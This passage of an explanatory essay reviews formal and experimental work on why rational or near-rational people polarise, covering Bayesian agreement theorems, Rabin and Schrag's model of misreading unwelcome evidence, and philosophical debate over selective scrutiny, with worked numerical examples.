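| Against H | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

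Ann expects her credence to stay at 0.50 on average, as the martingale property requires. But she expects Ben's to rise from 0.05 to 0.09, because she thinks a signal in favour of H is more likely than he does. Ben expects Ann's credence to fall from 0.50 to 0.34. The gap between them is now 0.45. Ann expects it to average 0.41 after the signal and Ben expects 0.29, though both know it could grow to 0.63.

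Kartik and colleagues prove that this holds for any such signal. Each person expects the other's posterior to lie, on average, between their two priors. Each also expects a more informative signal to bring the other's posterior closer, on average, to her own prior. One signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first would reproduce the second. If the evidence were certain to reveal the truth, Ann would expect Ben's posterior to average 0.50, her own prior, because she thinks there is an even chance that he will learn that H is true. Kartik and colleagues call this result "information validates the prior" and extend it to questions with more than two answers under further conditions on the priors and the evidence.

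The result makes predictable polarisation harder to explain than unpredicted polarisation. If two people expect that reading the same news will move their beliefs further apart, at least one of the assumptions must be false for them.

### Unlimited evidence

Joseph Doob proved a theorem in 1949 about what a single Bayesian can learn in the long run. In the finite case that Danenberg describes, the agent gives some credence to every possible answer and sees an endless series of independent signals. She knows how probable each signal is under each answer, and no other answer gives the signals the same probabilities as the true one. With probability 1, her credence in the true answer then converges to 1. Two people who both meet these conditions end up agreeing, however far apart they began, because they both reach the truth.

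Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give a more general version. If an agent's evidence keeps growing and eventually settles every question she has beliefs about, she must assign probability 1 to her credences converging to the truth. The philosopher Clark Glymour has objected that this shows only that Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it. The objection has less force when there are finitely many answers and the agent gives some credence to each, because anything she is certain of in advance must then have probability 1 conditional on every answer, including the true one.

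In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins compared two agents directly. They measured disagreement by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the agents' credences in any single event. It runs from 0, when they agree about everything, to 1, when one is certain that some event will happen and the other is certain that it will not. Blackwell and Dubins assumed that both agents see the same growing body of evidence and that Ann gives zero probability to every event to which Ben gives zero probability. The second condition is called absolute continuity. Ann must then give probability 1 to the distance between their beliefs shrinking to zero. For Ben to be equally sure, he must also give zero probability to every event to which Ann does, so that they rule out exactly the same events.

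QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, illustrates how quickly this can happen. A sceptic initially expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%, but neither rules out any range of biases. The coin actually lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses in a simulation, their probabilities for the next toss differ by about 0.01, but the total variation distance has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. That distance depends on the event they disagree about most, which here concerns the coin's exact bias. It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many tosses. The 1962 theorem does not cover this example, because both people gave zero probability to a bias of exactly 65%. The lecture instead uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to show that their beliefs merge.

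Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, see a conflict between the Blackwell–Dubins theorem and the American public's reaction to the September 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 32% of people in a poll believed Ford, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. Days later the figures were 45%, 33% and 22%. But the theorem concerns an unlimited supply of evidence, so a single hearing cannot contradict it. The totals are also consistent with nobody changing sides and some undecided people coming to believe one witness or the other.

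### Agreement from different evidence

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem covers the opposite situation, in which people start with the same prior and then receive different private information. As Freeborn and colleagues state it, if two rational agents have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

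To see why, suppose it were common knowledge that Ann's credence in an event is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.4. Let K be everything that is common knowledge between them. Ann might have received any of several pieces of private information compatible with K, but each would have led her to 0.7, because her credence is part of K. The common prior's probability for the event, conditional on K, is an average of her credences across these possibilities, so it must also be 0.7. The same argument applied to Ben gives 0.4, which is a contradiction, so Ann and Ben cannot have common knowledge of these different credences.

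This holds even if Ann and Ben do not exchange their evidence. But the theorem does not apply to people with different priors, which the supporters and opponents of the death penalty may have had.

### Priors that rule out different events

Nielsen and Stewart reject what they call the optimistic thesis about learning, that rational agents who learn the same evidence resolve their disagreements. They begin with finite evidence. Two experts forecast an election between two parties with two candidates each, and they give the first party probabilities of 5/12 and 7/12. They then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert considers the first party's winner its weaker candidate, while the second considers her its stronger one. Their probabilities for the first party move to 1/3 and 2/3. This does not contradict the two-hypothesis result, because the experts disagree about how probable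 these primary results were if the first party was going to win. The total variation distance between their forecasts for the four candidates is 1/3 before and after, so they have polarised about the party without disagreeing more overall.

People who agree about a claim can even be certain that they are about to disagree about it. Nielsen and Stewart adapt an example in which Ann gives an event a probability of 0.1 and Ben gives it 0.9. Suppose the event is rain tomorrow, and both regard a coin as fair and unrelated to the weather. Let M be the claim that either it will rain and the coin lands heads, or it will stay dry and the coin lands tails. Both give M a credence of 0.5. If they see the coin land heads, M is true if and only if it rains, so Ann's credence in M falls to 0.1 and Ben's rises to 0.9. If they see tails, Ann's rises to 0.9 and Ben's falls to 0.1. The theorem of Kartik and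 colleagues does not apply, because Ann and Ben disagree about how probable heads is if M is true.

Nielsen and Stewart question the assumption of absolute continuity in the theorems about unlimited evidence. They argue that rationality does not require it, since nobody has identified a prior whose zero-probability events everyone else should also give zero probability. People cannot avoid the problem by giving every possibility a positive probability when there are as many possibilities as points on a line. Absolute continuity also does not measure how close two people's opinions are. It can hold when their credences in an event are 0.99 and 0.01, but it fails if Ann gives the event a probability of one in a million and Ben gives it zero.

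The philosopher John Earman has suggested that decisions about what to give zero probability may help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that making agreement on these decisions part of the definition cannot show that real groups of researchers agree on them.

They then replace absolute continuity with a weaker assumption, that Ben gives positive probability to every finite body of evidence that Ann considers possible. They prove that Ann must then be certain that the total variation distance between her beliefs and Ben's will either shrink to zero or grow to its maximum of 1. They call this the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law.

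Two people who watch the same coin being tossed may or may not come to agree about its bias. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.5 that the coin is exactly fair and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over every possible bias. Ben spreads all his credence evenly over the biases, so his credence that the coin is exactly fair is 0. Both consider every finite sequence of heads and tails possible. If the coin is biased, Ann's credence that it is fair falls towards 0 and her beliefs merge with Ben's. If it is fair, her credence rises towards 1 while Ben's stays at 0. Ann therefore gives a probability of 0.5 to their coming to agree, whereas Ben is certain that they will.

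Nielsen and Stewart use "polarisation" for the outcome in which the distance between two people's probabilities reaches its maximum. Here only Ann's credence that the coin is fair has moved, so the two people diverge and end in limit disagreement, but they do not move in opposite directions. Both people's probabilities for heads on the next toss still approach 0.5, so their permanent disagreement makes almost no difference to what they expect to see next.

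## Rabin and Schrag's model of a learner who misreads unwelcome evidence

The theorems on shared evidence assume that people register each signal correctly. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, drop that assumption. Their learner follows Bayes' rule, but she sometimes mistakes evidence against her current opinion for evidence in its favour, without knowing that she does so. She can become certain of a falsehood even with unlimited evidence, and two such learners can become certain of opposite conclusions.

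### The model

In Rabin and Schrag's example, a teacher wants to know which of two pupils, Marta or Bart, is smarter. She begins with a credence of 0.5 that it is Marta and 0.5 that it is Bart. She receives independent signals, such as the pupils' answers in class. Each signal points to the smarter pupil with probability θ, which is above 0.5, and to the other pupil with probability 1 - θ.

While the teacher is undecided, she reads signals correctly. Once she favours one pupil, she reads supporting signals correctly, but with probability q she misreads a signal against her view as a signal for it. She then updates on what she thinks she saw. If θ is 0.6, each reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so three more readings for Marta than for Bart give her odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, that Marta is smarter. If q is 0, she is an ordinary Bayesian, and if q is 1, she always favours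 the pupil her first signal supported.

In the model, q does not depend on how confident the teacher is. Rabin and Schrag think it more realistic for q to rise with confidence, but expect this would not change the main results.

Rabin and Schrag consider a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross better evidence for this bias than the death-penalty experiment. Seventy undergraduates judged the reading level of a nine-year-old girl after seeing her in either a prosperous or a poor neighbourhood. Those who saw nothing else placed her at grade 4.29 and grade 3.90 respectively. Others, who also watched a video of her answering questions with mixed success, placed her at 4.67 and 3.71. The same video seems to have raised one group's estimate and lowered the other's. In the death-penalty experiment, supporters and opponents might have been different kinds of people who would read the studies differently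 whatever they currently believed. Darley and Gross created the difference in opinion themselves, which makes that explanation much less plausible.

### When a false belief strengthens itself

Suppose Marta is smarter but the teacher currently favours Bart. The next signal points to Bart with probability 1 - θ, and she reads it correctly. It points to Marta with probability θ, and she misreads a fraction q of such signals. The probability that she sees support for her false belief is therefore (1 - θ) + qθ. The belief tends to grow stronger if this is more than one half:

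1 - θ + qθ > 1/2

qθ > θ - 1/2

q > 1 - 1/(2θ)

The threshold is 1/6 when θ = 0.6 and 1/3 when θ = 0.75. If the share of unwelcome signals she misreads is at or below the threshold, she eventually abandons the false belief every time she adopts it, and she ends up certain of the truth. Above the threshold, there is some chance that she never abandons the false belief.

Rabin and Schrag note that a learner who merely overlooked unwelcome signals would behave similarly. Her threshold would be twice as high (1/3 when θ = 0.6), because overlooking a signal leaves her opinion unchanged, while misreading it strengthens her opinion.

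### A worked case

Let θ be 0.6 and q be 0.4, and suppose again that Marta is smarter. The teacher's lead is the number of readings for the pupil she favours minus the number for the other pupil. It is a random walk, which means it moves up or down by one at each step. When the teacher wrongly favours Bart, the lead rises with probability 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64 and falls with probability 0.36. When she rightly favours Marta, it rises with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 and falls with probability 0.24.

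1. Let r be the chance that a lead of one for Bart ever returns to zero. It may fall at once, with probability 0.36. Otherwise it rises to two and must later fall by one twice, so r = 0.36 + 0.64r². The solutions are 1 and 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625, and the smaller one applies because the walk drifts upwards.
2. By the same argument, a lead of one for Marta returns to zero with probability 0.24/0.76 = 0.316.
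3. Let W be the chance that the teacher ends up certain of Bart. Her first signal points to Bart with probability 0.4. She then either stays on his side for ever, with probability 0.4375, or returns to even odds and starts afresh. If her first signal points to Marta, she can end up with Bart only by returning to even odds first.

W = 0.4 × (0.4375 + 0.5625W) + 0.6 × 0.316W

W = 0.175/0.5855 = 0.299

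She therefore ends up certain of the truth about 70% of the time and of the falsehood about 30%. An unbiased person who saw seven signals and went with the majority would be right 71% of the time.

If two such teachers each see their own signals, they end up on opposite sides with probability 2 × 0.299 × 0.701, or about 42%. Both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. The chance of permanent error depends on the quality of the evidence as well as on the bias:

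| Chance of misreading (q) | θ = 0.60 | θ = 0.67 | θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 26% | 12% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 30% | 18% | 7% |
| 0.50 | 34% | 24% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 31% | 22% |

A learner who initially favours the wrong hypothesis does worse. Rabin and Schrag give the example of someone who has a credence of 0.6 in the wrong hypothesis, receives signals that are correct only 55% of the time, and has a one-in-three chance of misreading a signal that conflicts with her current belief. She has a nearly 80% chance of never giving up her initial belief.

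The model also produces polarisation from shared evidence. Suppose two teachers already favour different pupils and both see the next signal. The signal must be unwelcome to one of them, and she misreads it with probability 0.4. If she does, their credences move in opposite directions. If she reads it correctly, both credences move the same way and the ratio between their odds does not change. As long as they favour different pupils, that ratio can therefore grow but never shrink, whereas for two ordinary Bayesians it would stay fixed. The teachers agree on the likelihoods, so by the two-hypothesis theorem their credences could not move in opposite directions if they had registered the same evidence.

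### What an observer should infer

Rabin and Schrag also consider an observer who has no evidence of his own but knows about the teacher's bias and learns what the teacher has perceived. If θ is 0.6 and q is 0.4, a reading that agrees with the teacher's current view has a likelihood ratio of 0.76/0.64, or about 1.19, because some of those readings are mistakes. A reading that goes against the teacher's current view has the full ratio of 1.5, because the teacher never mistakes evidence for her view as evidence against it.

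Suppose the teacher has perceived three signals for Marta (M) and two for Bart (B). Her credence that Marta is smarter is 0.60 regardless of the order of the signals, but the observer's credence depends on that order.

| What the observer knows | Teacher's credence in Marta | Observer's credence in Marta |
|---|---|---|
| The order was M, M, M, B, B | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| The order was B, B, M, M, M | 0.60 | 0.65 |
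| Only the totals | 0.60 | 0.55 |

In the first case the teacher has favoured Marta since the first signal. Two of her three readings for Marta may be misreadings, while both readings for Bart are genuine, so she is overconfident. In the second case the teacher has only just come to favour Marta, and before that she was prone to misread evidence for Marta as evidence for Bart. Learners who have recently changed their minds are underconfident for this reason.

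An observer who knows only the totals cannot tell which of these has happened. Rabin and Schrag prove that once the learner has had more than one signal, the observer should always be less confident than the learner. The learner has probably spent more time on her present side than on the other, so most of her errors will have favoured it.

Sometimes the observer should think the learner's belief more likely false than true. With θ = 0.75 and q = 0.95, a learner who has perceived four signals for Marta and three for Bart puts the odds in Marta's favour at 3, but the observer puts them at 0.63. Such a mixed record is very unlikely when the bias is this severe. The problem is more common when the bias is milder. With θ = 0.6 and q = 0.5, after 50 signals about 27% of learners hold a belief that the observer would consider probably wrong. Even so, an observer who knows only which pupil the learner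 favours should favour the same one.

Combining the opinions of several learners is harder. Suppose θ is 0.6, two people report a credence of 0.6 in A, and a third reports 0.77 in B. If they are unbiased, the first two have each seen one more signal for A than for B, and the third has seen three more for B than for A, so the pooled evidence favours B. If they are so biased that only their first signals were informative, the majority for A may be a better guide. Rabin and Schrag lean towards following the majority, but they note that if everyone is known to have seen a great deal of evidence, a weak belief in A suggests that the evidence was mixed, which may itself be evidence for B.

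### Guessing and then forgetting the guess

Rabin and Schrag assume the misreading rather than derive it from anything more basic, though they discuss several possible sources. To illustrate one, they describe a teacher who marks an unclear answer more generously because it comes from a pupil she thinks able. This can be sensible, but she is mistaken to then treat the higher mark as further evidence of the pupil's ability.

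Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, build a model around that mistake. Some signals clearly favour A or B, and others are unclear. Unclear signals are equally common whichever hypothesis is true, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and a Bayesian with a full memory would ignore them. The agents instead interpret each one as supporting whichever hypothesis they currently favour, then store that interpretation and forget that the signal was unclear.

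In one example from Fryer and colleagues, a clear signal is correct two times in three, so it doubles or halves a person's odds. Ann starts with a credence of 0.75 in A and Ben with 0.25, and they see the same signals.

| Signal | Ann | Ben | Ann, ignoring unclear signals | Ben, ignoring unclear signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| For A | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
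| Unclear | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Unclear | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| For B | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| For A | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Unclear | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| For A | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Three of the four clear signals favour A, and the four together should have moved Ben's probability of A to 0.57. It falls to 0.14 because he has counted three unclear signals as evidence for B.

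If p is the accuracy of the underlying signals, permanent error becomes possible when the share of unclear signals exceeds 1 - 1/(2p). This is Rabin and Schrag's threshold with the share of unclear signals in place of q. The thresholds match because the agent remembers an unclear signal that really pointed against her belief as support for it. Above the threshold, two people with opposite leanings who see identical evidence may become certain of opposite answers, and the chance of this approaches 1 as the share of unclear signals approaches 1.

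Fryer and colleagues argue that interpreting unclear evidence to fit one's current belief can be close to optimal for someone with limited memory. Their agent has to act on each signal as it arrives, and her current belief is her best guide to what an unclear signal means. If she cares mainly about the present, she loses little by always following that belief. If she is patient, she does better to interpret unclear signals at random for a long initial period and follow her belief only after that.

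Rabin and Schrag also apply the idea to a quantity on a continuous scale. The agent shifts each signal towards her existing estimate before updating on it, so she counts that estimate twice. If her initial uncertainty equals the noise in a single signal, the weight on her starting estimate falls towards one half but never below it. Two people who start 10 points apart and see the same signals would then end up 5 points apart. The gap between them shrinks throughout, so this version of the model gives limit disagreement without polarisation.

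### The online experiment

Fryer and colleagues tested the model on 608 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants rated their belief that human activity causes rising temperatures and their belief that the death penalty deters murder, each on a scale from -8 to 8. For each topic they then read six short summaries of real research, rated which side each one supported, and rated their own belief again. Unlike the 1979 experiment, this one did not select people with strong opinions, and it measured beliefs before and after the reading.

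People's prior beliefs affected their interpretations, with ratings of a summary differing by about 0.8 standard deviations between the two ends of the belief scale. The effect appeared for summaries on both sides and for unclear ones. Fryer and colleagues accept that this effect alone is compatible with Bayes' rule, since a reader can reasonably use her prior beliefs to judge what an unclear summary shows.

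Their evidence for the second step, in which people treat their own interpretation as new evidence, is the number of people who became more extreme. The summaries were close to neutral on average, so someone who just averaged them with her prior should have moved towards zero or not moved at all.

| Share of participants who moved away from | Climate change | Death penalty | At least one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
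| Zero | 22.9% | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| The average final belief | 32.9% | 32.9% | 55.1% |

The published abstract reports that over half of the participants showed polarising behaviour, referring to the 55.1% who moved outwards on at least one topic. On each topic separately, about two-thirds did not move outwards. If movements on the two topics were independent, we would expect 55.0% of participants to move outwards at least once, almost exactly the share observed. Careless or inconsistent answers could produce that pattern, and there was no comparison group to show how much people's answers would have varied without the summaries. The overall spread of beliefs increased significantly for climate change but not for the death penalty.

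Another result fits neither model well. In Rabin and Schrag's model, people read welcome evidence correctly and misread unwelcome evidence. Participants tended to do the opposite. Among those who believed in human-caused warming, people with stronger beliefs exaggerated the supporting summaries more, but strength of belief had no significant effect on how they read the opposing ones. The death-penalty ratings showed a similar pattern on both sides. Fryer and colleagues warn that these comparisons may lack statistical power, and only 67 participants started out doubting human-caused warming.

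### Limited resources or motivated reasoning

Fryer and colleagues attribute polarisation to limited memory, not to a wish to believe one thing or another. *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, a paper by Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, directly compares limited mental resources with motivated reasoning. They adapted a medical task from Jern and colleagues in which a patient has one of four diseases, two of each type, and two test results conflict. Participants learned different facts about how common each disease was, so ideal Bayesians who saw the same test results would sometimes polarise, with one person's credence in one type of disease falling from 0.35 to 0.17 and another's rising from 0.65 to 0.83.

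In the first study, of 314 American adults, 44.8% of those who should have polarised became more confident in their initial view, compared with 30.5% in a control condition. But their average confidence rose no more than the control group's. People whose test results should have made them less confident did become much less confident on average.

Gelpí and colleagues compared these answers with computer models. Their limited-resource models consider only a few possible diseases at a time, and their motivated models are also more likely to include a preferred one. A model that considers just two possibilities at a time fitted best, and the data supported it about 9 times as strongly as the ideal Bayesian model. It changes its estimates more slowly than an ideal Bayesian, so limited resources reduced polarisation here.

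The second study gave 1,206 people a reason to prefer one answer. Some read about a problem in their home state, such as a polluted lake, where one possible cause would require a 5% rise in their taxes. They rated the issue as more relevant to them, but the tax did not significantly affect how they revised their beliefs. The two-possibility model without motivation again fitted best, and the evidence for it was more than 200 times as strong as for any motivated version.

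Gelpí and colleagues tested only one way of modelling motivation, and an imaginary tax is a weak motive compared with a lifelong political commitment. However, they found that liberals and moderates were more inclined from the start to blame human activity for acid lakes and soil, whichever cause the initial information favoured, so motives and politics may affect which background beliefs people bring to a problem. The task also involved only two test results, so errors had little opportunity to build up slowly, as they do in the other two models.

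### Whether these learners are Bayesian

Rabin's lecture slides, *Cognitive Biases* (2016), classify the 1999 model as "quasi-Bayesian". Rabin and Schrag's learner has the right theory of how the evidence arises but misreads the signals. Some other quasi-Bayesians have a false but consistent theory of how their evidence arises, which is a fair description of selection neglect.

The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly to her readings, but she violates the requirement of total evidence because she ignores how she came to have them. If she knew q and corrected for it, as one can correct for a known filter, unlimited evidence would lead her to the truth.

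Her beliefs also violate the martingale property. Suppose θ is 0.6, q is 0.4, and her credence in A is 0.60 after one signal. The next reading will take it to 0.69 or back to 0.50, and she calculates that the average will be 0.60. In fact it will average 0.65 if A is true and 0.62 if A is false. Her credence in A will therefore rise on average whether or not A is true, and an outsider could profit from this. He could pay her 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true, then sell it back after the next signal at the price she then thinks fair. She would regard both trades as fair but lose two to five cents on average. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) proves more generally that another party can exploit a learner with this bias if there is any signal that she sometimes misreads.

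The agents in Fryer and colleagues' model fail for a related reason. They discard part of their evidence, the fact that a signal was unclear, and their polarisation depends on this. It is harder to say whether the experiment's participants were Bayesian. Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment can strictly rule out that they were, because a participant's change of mind might follow from other beliefs that nobody asked about.

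## Selective scrutiny and selective attention

Rabin and Schrag's learner goes wrong by misreading evidence. People who read every item correctly can still end up with lopsided evidence if their opinions or habits affect what they examine or notice. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that someone who examines unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence can reasonably become more confident in her original view. On his blog *Stranger Apologies*, Dorst presents a model in which people who notice different things come to disagree, although each learns only truths.

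### Kelly's defence of extra scrutiny

Kelly asks how both camps in the capital punishment experiment could have become more confident. One possible answer is dogmatism, which he takes from a paradox of the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who believes that executions deter murder can infer that any evidence against deterrence is misleading, and it seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence. Kelly agrees with Gilbert Harman that this reasoning is mistaken, because once she has the contrary evidence, she may no longer be justified in the belief that gave her a reason to ignore it.

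Kelly reads the psychological research as showing that people pay more attention to evidence against their views. He illustrates the difference between dismissing such evidence and scrutinising it with two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato who doubts that the soul is immortal and hears Socrates argue that it is. The first Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, but he doesn't look for it. The second has the same doubt, which leads him to study the argument closely and find an equivocation he would otherwise have missed. Only the second can say what is wrong with the argument, and the equivocation would be just as good a reason to reject it if a believer in immortality had found it.

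Extra scrutiny can turn up flaws in a study's method. Kelly cites experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard as evidence that people are better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieve the conclusion. Scrutiny can also turn up rival explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than a neighbouring state without it. A believer in deterrence already has an explanation and stops there, while a sceptic looks for another. Kelly holds that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives a person is aware of. His example is the argument that organisms suit their environments because God designed them, which Darwin's theory weakened simply by offering a second explanation.

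When people think of a rival explanation for a study's result, they give the study a lower likelihood ratio. If two studies are equally strong and each camp thinks of rival explanations only for the one it finds unwelcome, the camps polarise. Bayes' rule takes the list of possibilities as given, so it does not cover thinking of a new explanation. Kelly notes that the philosopher Chihara considers this a fatal problem for orthodox Bayesianism.

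Kelly separates the practical question of how much effort to spend on a piece of evidence from the question of how confident to be afterwards. Having a plane to catch is a good reason to stop thinking about a study but has no bearing on whether its conclusion is true. He also doubts that unequal effort is unreasonable, since scientists work much harder to explain anomalies than to find new explanations for things their theories already explain.

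### Same studies, different total evidence

One objection is that the order in which people encounter evidence should not matter. Kelly accepts this principle, which he calls the commutativity of evidence, and uses it to argue against dogmatism. If two equally reliable authorities contradict each other, a dogmatist will believe whichever one she consulted first.

Kelly also uses it against a milder view from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who thought it reasonable to give more credence to studies that agree with a well-supported belief. On his reading, someone who read the supportive studies first would end up more confident than someone who read the same studies in reverse order. A Bayesian can distrust an unwelcome study without this problem, because later studies also change her opinion of earlier ones, and her final credence is the same in either order.

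Extra scrutiny seems to violate the principle too, since the first study a person reads can determine which later ones she scrutinises closely. Kelly replies by distinguishing two senses of "evidence". In the narrow sense, evidence is data, such as murder rates. In the broad sense, it is everything a person is aware of that affects what she should believe, including the flaws she has found and the rival explanations she has thought of. Two people who read the same studies in different orders may finish with different evidence in the broad sense, and each can be right to believe what her own evidence supports. In Bayesian terms, they have different total evidence, so the theorems about shared evidence do not apply to them.

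The argument is less secure as an explanation of the 1979 results. Kelly treats polarisation after mixed evidence as well confirmed, but the later experiments cast doubt on this. The two groups of students had also begun to diverge before they had any methods to criticise, although they could already have been thinking of rival explanations.

### Whether to discount a one-sided search

Kelly thinks that polarised people should reconsider their beliefs once they understand how they became polarised. He imagines knowing a man called Leopold only through an acquaintance who passes on everything bad about him and holds back everything good. Thinking badly of Leopold is reasonable for someone who doesn't know about this filtering, but it would be unreasonable not to reconsider after finding out. In the same way, Kelly argues, people who know about selective scrutiny know which way it has probably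 skewed their evidence, and they should be less confident of the beliefs it has favoured.

Kelly is less sure about people who are unaware of it. Their position resembles that of Leopold's critic, except that their own thinking causes the skew. He suspects that this is why opinions about such cases, including his own, waver.

Kelly's advice applies most to long-held beliefs. Someone may admit that she first adopted a view for poor reasons, but feel secure because she now has better ones. Kelly replies that having believed it for so long may be why she has those better reasons and lacks equally good ones against the view.

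A simple example shows how large the discount should be. Suppose half of all studies of deterrence have a hidden flaw that makes their findings no better than a coin toss, and the other half are sound and reach the right answer 75% of the time. Anyone who examines a study closely can tell which kind it is. A sound study has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of its conclusion, and a flawed one has a ratio of 1. An unexamined study is right 62.5% of the time, so its ratio is 0.625/0.375, or about 1.67.

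Carla begins with a credence of 0.6 that executions deter murder, and Dan with 0.4. They both read one study that supports deterrence and one that opposes it, but each examines only the study that contradicts their own leaning. The table shows the results when they give the unexamined study its correct likelihood ratio and when they treat it as though it had passed examination.

| Which studies are flawed | Carla, correct ratio | Dan, correct ratio | Carla, ratio of 3 | Dan, ratio of 3 |
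|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Only the pro-deterrence study | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Only the anti-deterrence study | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With the correct ratio, Carla and Dan polarise if both studies are flawed, justifiably, because each has found a real flaw that the other has not. If both studies are sound, they change sides. Neither can expect the examination to favour their own view, and Carla's average posterior is still 0.6. With a ratio of 3, neither ever moves towards the other's view, whether or not the studies are flawed, and anyone who knows their habits can predict this.

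In this example, Carla should discount the study she did not examine, but she need not correct further for having been selective. She can make this correction easily because she remembers which study she checked. Someone with a long-held belief usually remembers the arguments for it but not how she came to collect them, so Kelly's general advice to be less confident suits her better.

*Belief patterns with information processing*, by the economist Federico Vaccari, uses a model to show that a Bayesian may have good reason to examine unwelcome evidence more closely. Two people bet on whether A or B is true, and each wins 1 for a correct guess. The believer's credence in A is 0.7 and the sceptic's is 0.3. They receive the same two-part report. The first part is free to read and right 60% of the time, while the second costs 0.1 to read but is right 80% of the time.

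Suppose the first part favours A. The believer's credence in A rises to 0.78, so she has a 78% chance of winning if she bets on A. Reading the second part would raise that chance only to 80%, which is not worth the cost, so she stops. The sceptic's credence in A rises to 0.39, so she has a 61% chance of winning if she bets on B. Reading the second part would raise that chance to 80%, so she pays to read it. If it favours B, her credence in A drops to 0.14. The gap between their credences has then grown from 0.40 to 0.64, and the two have moved in opposite directions.

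With these numbers, the two people polarise whenever the two parts of the report conflict, which happens 44% of the time. When the parts agree, the gap between the two people shrinks to 0.06. The average gap after the report is 0.31, so although scrutiny that takes effort can polarise two Bayesians, in this example it brings them closer on average.

### Flaws that nobody looked for

In *Evidentialism and belief polarization*, McWilliams (2021) accepts Kelly's description of the psychology but denies that the resulting beliefs are justified. Both philosophers argue within evidentialism, the view that what a person is justified in believing depends on the evidence she has, but they disagree about what counts as having evidence.

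Westfall's *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous* explains the central idea of a motivated defeater, a flaw that a person could recognise just by thinking further about her evidence but misses because she has no motive to do so. McWilliams counts such flaws as part of the person's evidence, so if Carla's favourite study has one, Carla cannot rely on the study. McWilliams also appeals to the common-sense view that Carla's belief seems unjustified, but the belief of someone who simply hears it from Carla does not. McWilliams warns that repeated one-sided scrutiny could make people very confident after only shallow thought about bad evidence.

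Westfall objects that this standard is too strict. People's motives could vary without limit, so any flaw that endless reflection would reveal would count, and nobody who had overlooked a subtle mistake could be justified. He prefers a standard for people with limited time that still requires some minimum of scrutiny. This requirement answers the worry about shallow thought, though he admits he can't say exactly where the minimum lies. He borrows an example from the philosopher Errol Lord, in which a man misses what his wife tells him because he is reading a magazine. The man was in a position to know what she said, but not what is written on a slip of paper hidden in a book on his shelf. Westfall thinks that people are likewise in a position to notice some of the flaws they overlook, but not others.

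Westfall defends unequal scrutiny above a minimum level. If someone you know to be kind appears to do something unkind, it makes sense to look for another explanation, because the appearance is probably misleading. Spending as long on her kind acts would be a waste of time. Westfall accepts that this defence is weaker if the original opinion was unjustified.

Westfall disagrees with Kelly on two points. He thinks Kelly's sense of "evidence" is so broad that nobody could discover something new in a body of evidence by considering it, because considering it would change the evidence. He prefers to say that people with limited time should sometimes let the order of evidence affect their beliefs. He also denies that people should become less confident merely because they recognise that these mechanisms have polarised them. If the arguments on the other side are poor, as he thinks they are in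 disputes about vaccines, examining them mainly for errors is a sensible use of time. Anyone who thinks that disagreement with equally capable people should lower one's confidence can apply that view here, but he thinks polarisation adds no special reason for doubt.

McWilliams and Westfall argue about whether an unnoticed flaw is part of a person's evidence. A Bayesian can assign a probability to a flaw without having found one, as Carla does when she uses a ratio of 1.67. She needs to know only how often studies like the one she favours are flawed, not whether that one is. Westfall's example of the kind friend is a good argument about where to look, but it does not justify treating an unexamined study as though it had passed scrutiny.

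In *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism*, McWilliams argues that evidentialism does not imply that beliefs formed through one-sided gathering and processing of evidence are unjustified. Since such beliefs seem unjustified, she concludes that evidentialism may not be a complete theory of justification.

Kelly returned to the subject in a 2022 conference talk, *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias*. In the abstract, he says that his earlier argument relied on the best psychological account available at the time and that he will re-examine it in light of newer work. He asks whether the reasoning is biased in an objectionable sense, given that vision and good inductive reasoning also depend on what scientists call biases. He also argues that sharing evidence between opposed groups would often benefit society, but that individuals may have good practical reasons not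 to do so.

In another 2022 abstract, for *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that people who face mixed evidence can foresee their own polarisation, and that this counts against a wide range of Bayesian explanations. Carla and Dan can foresee theirs only if they give the unexamined study too much weight.

### Dorst's ideological Bayesians

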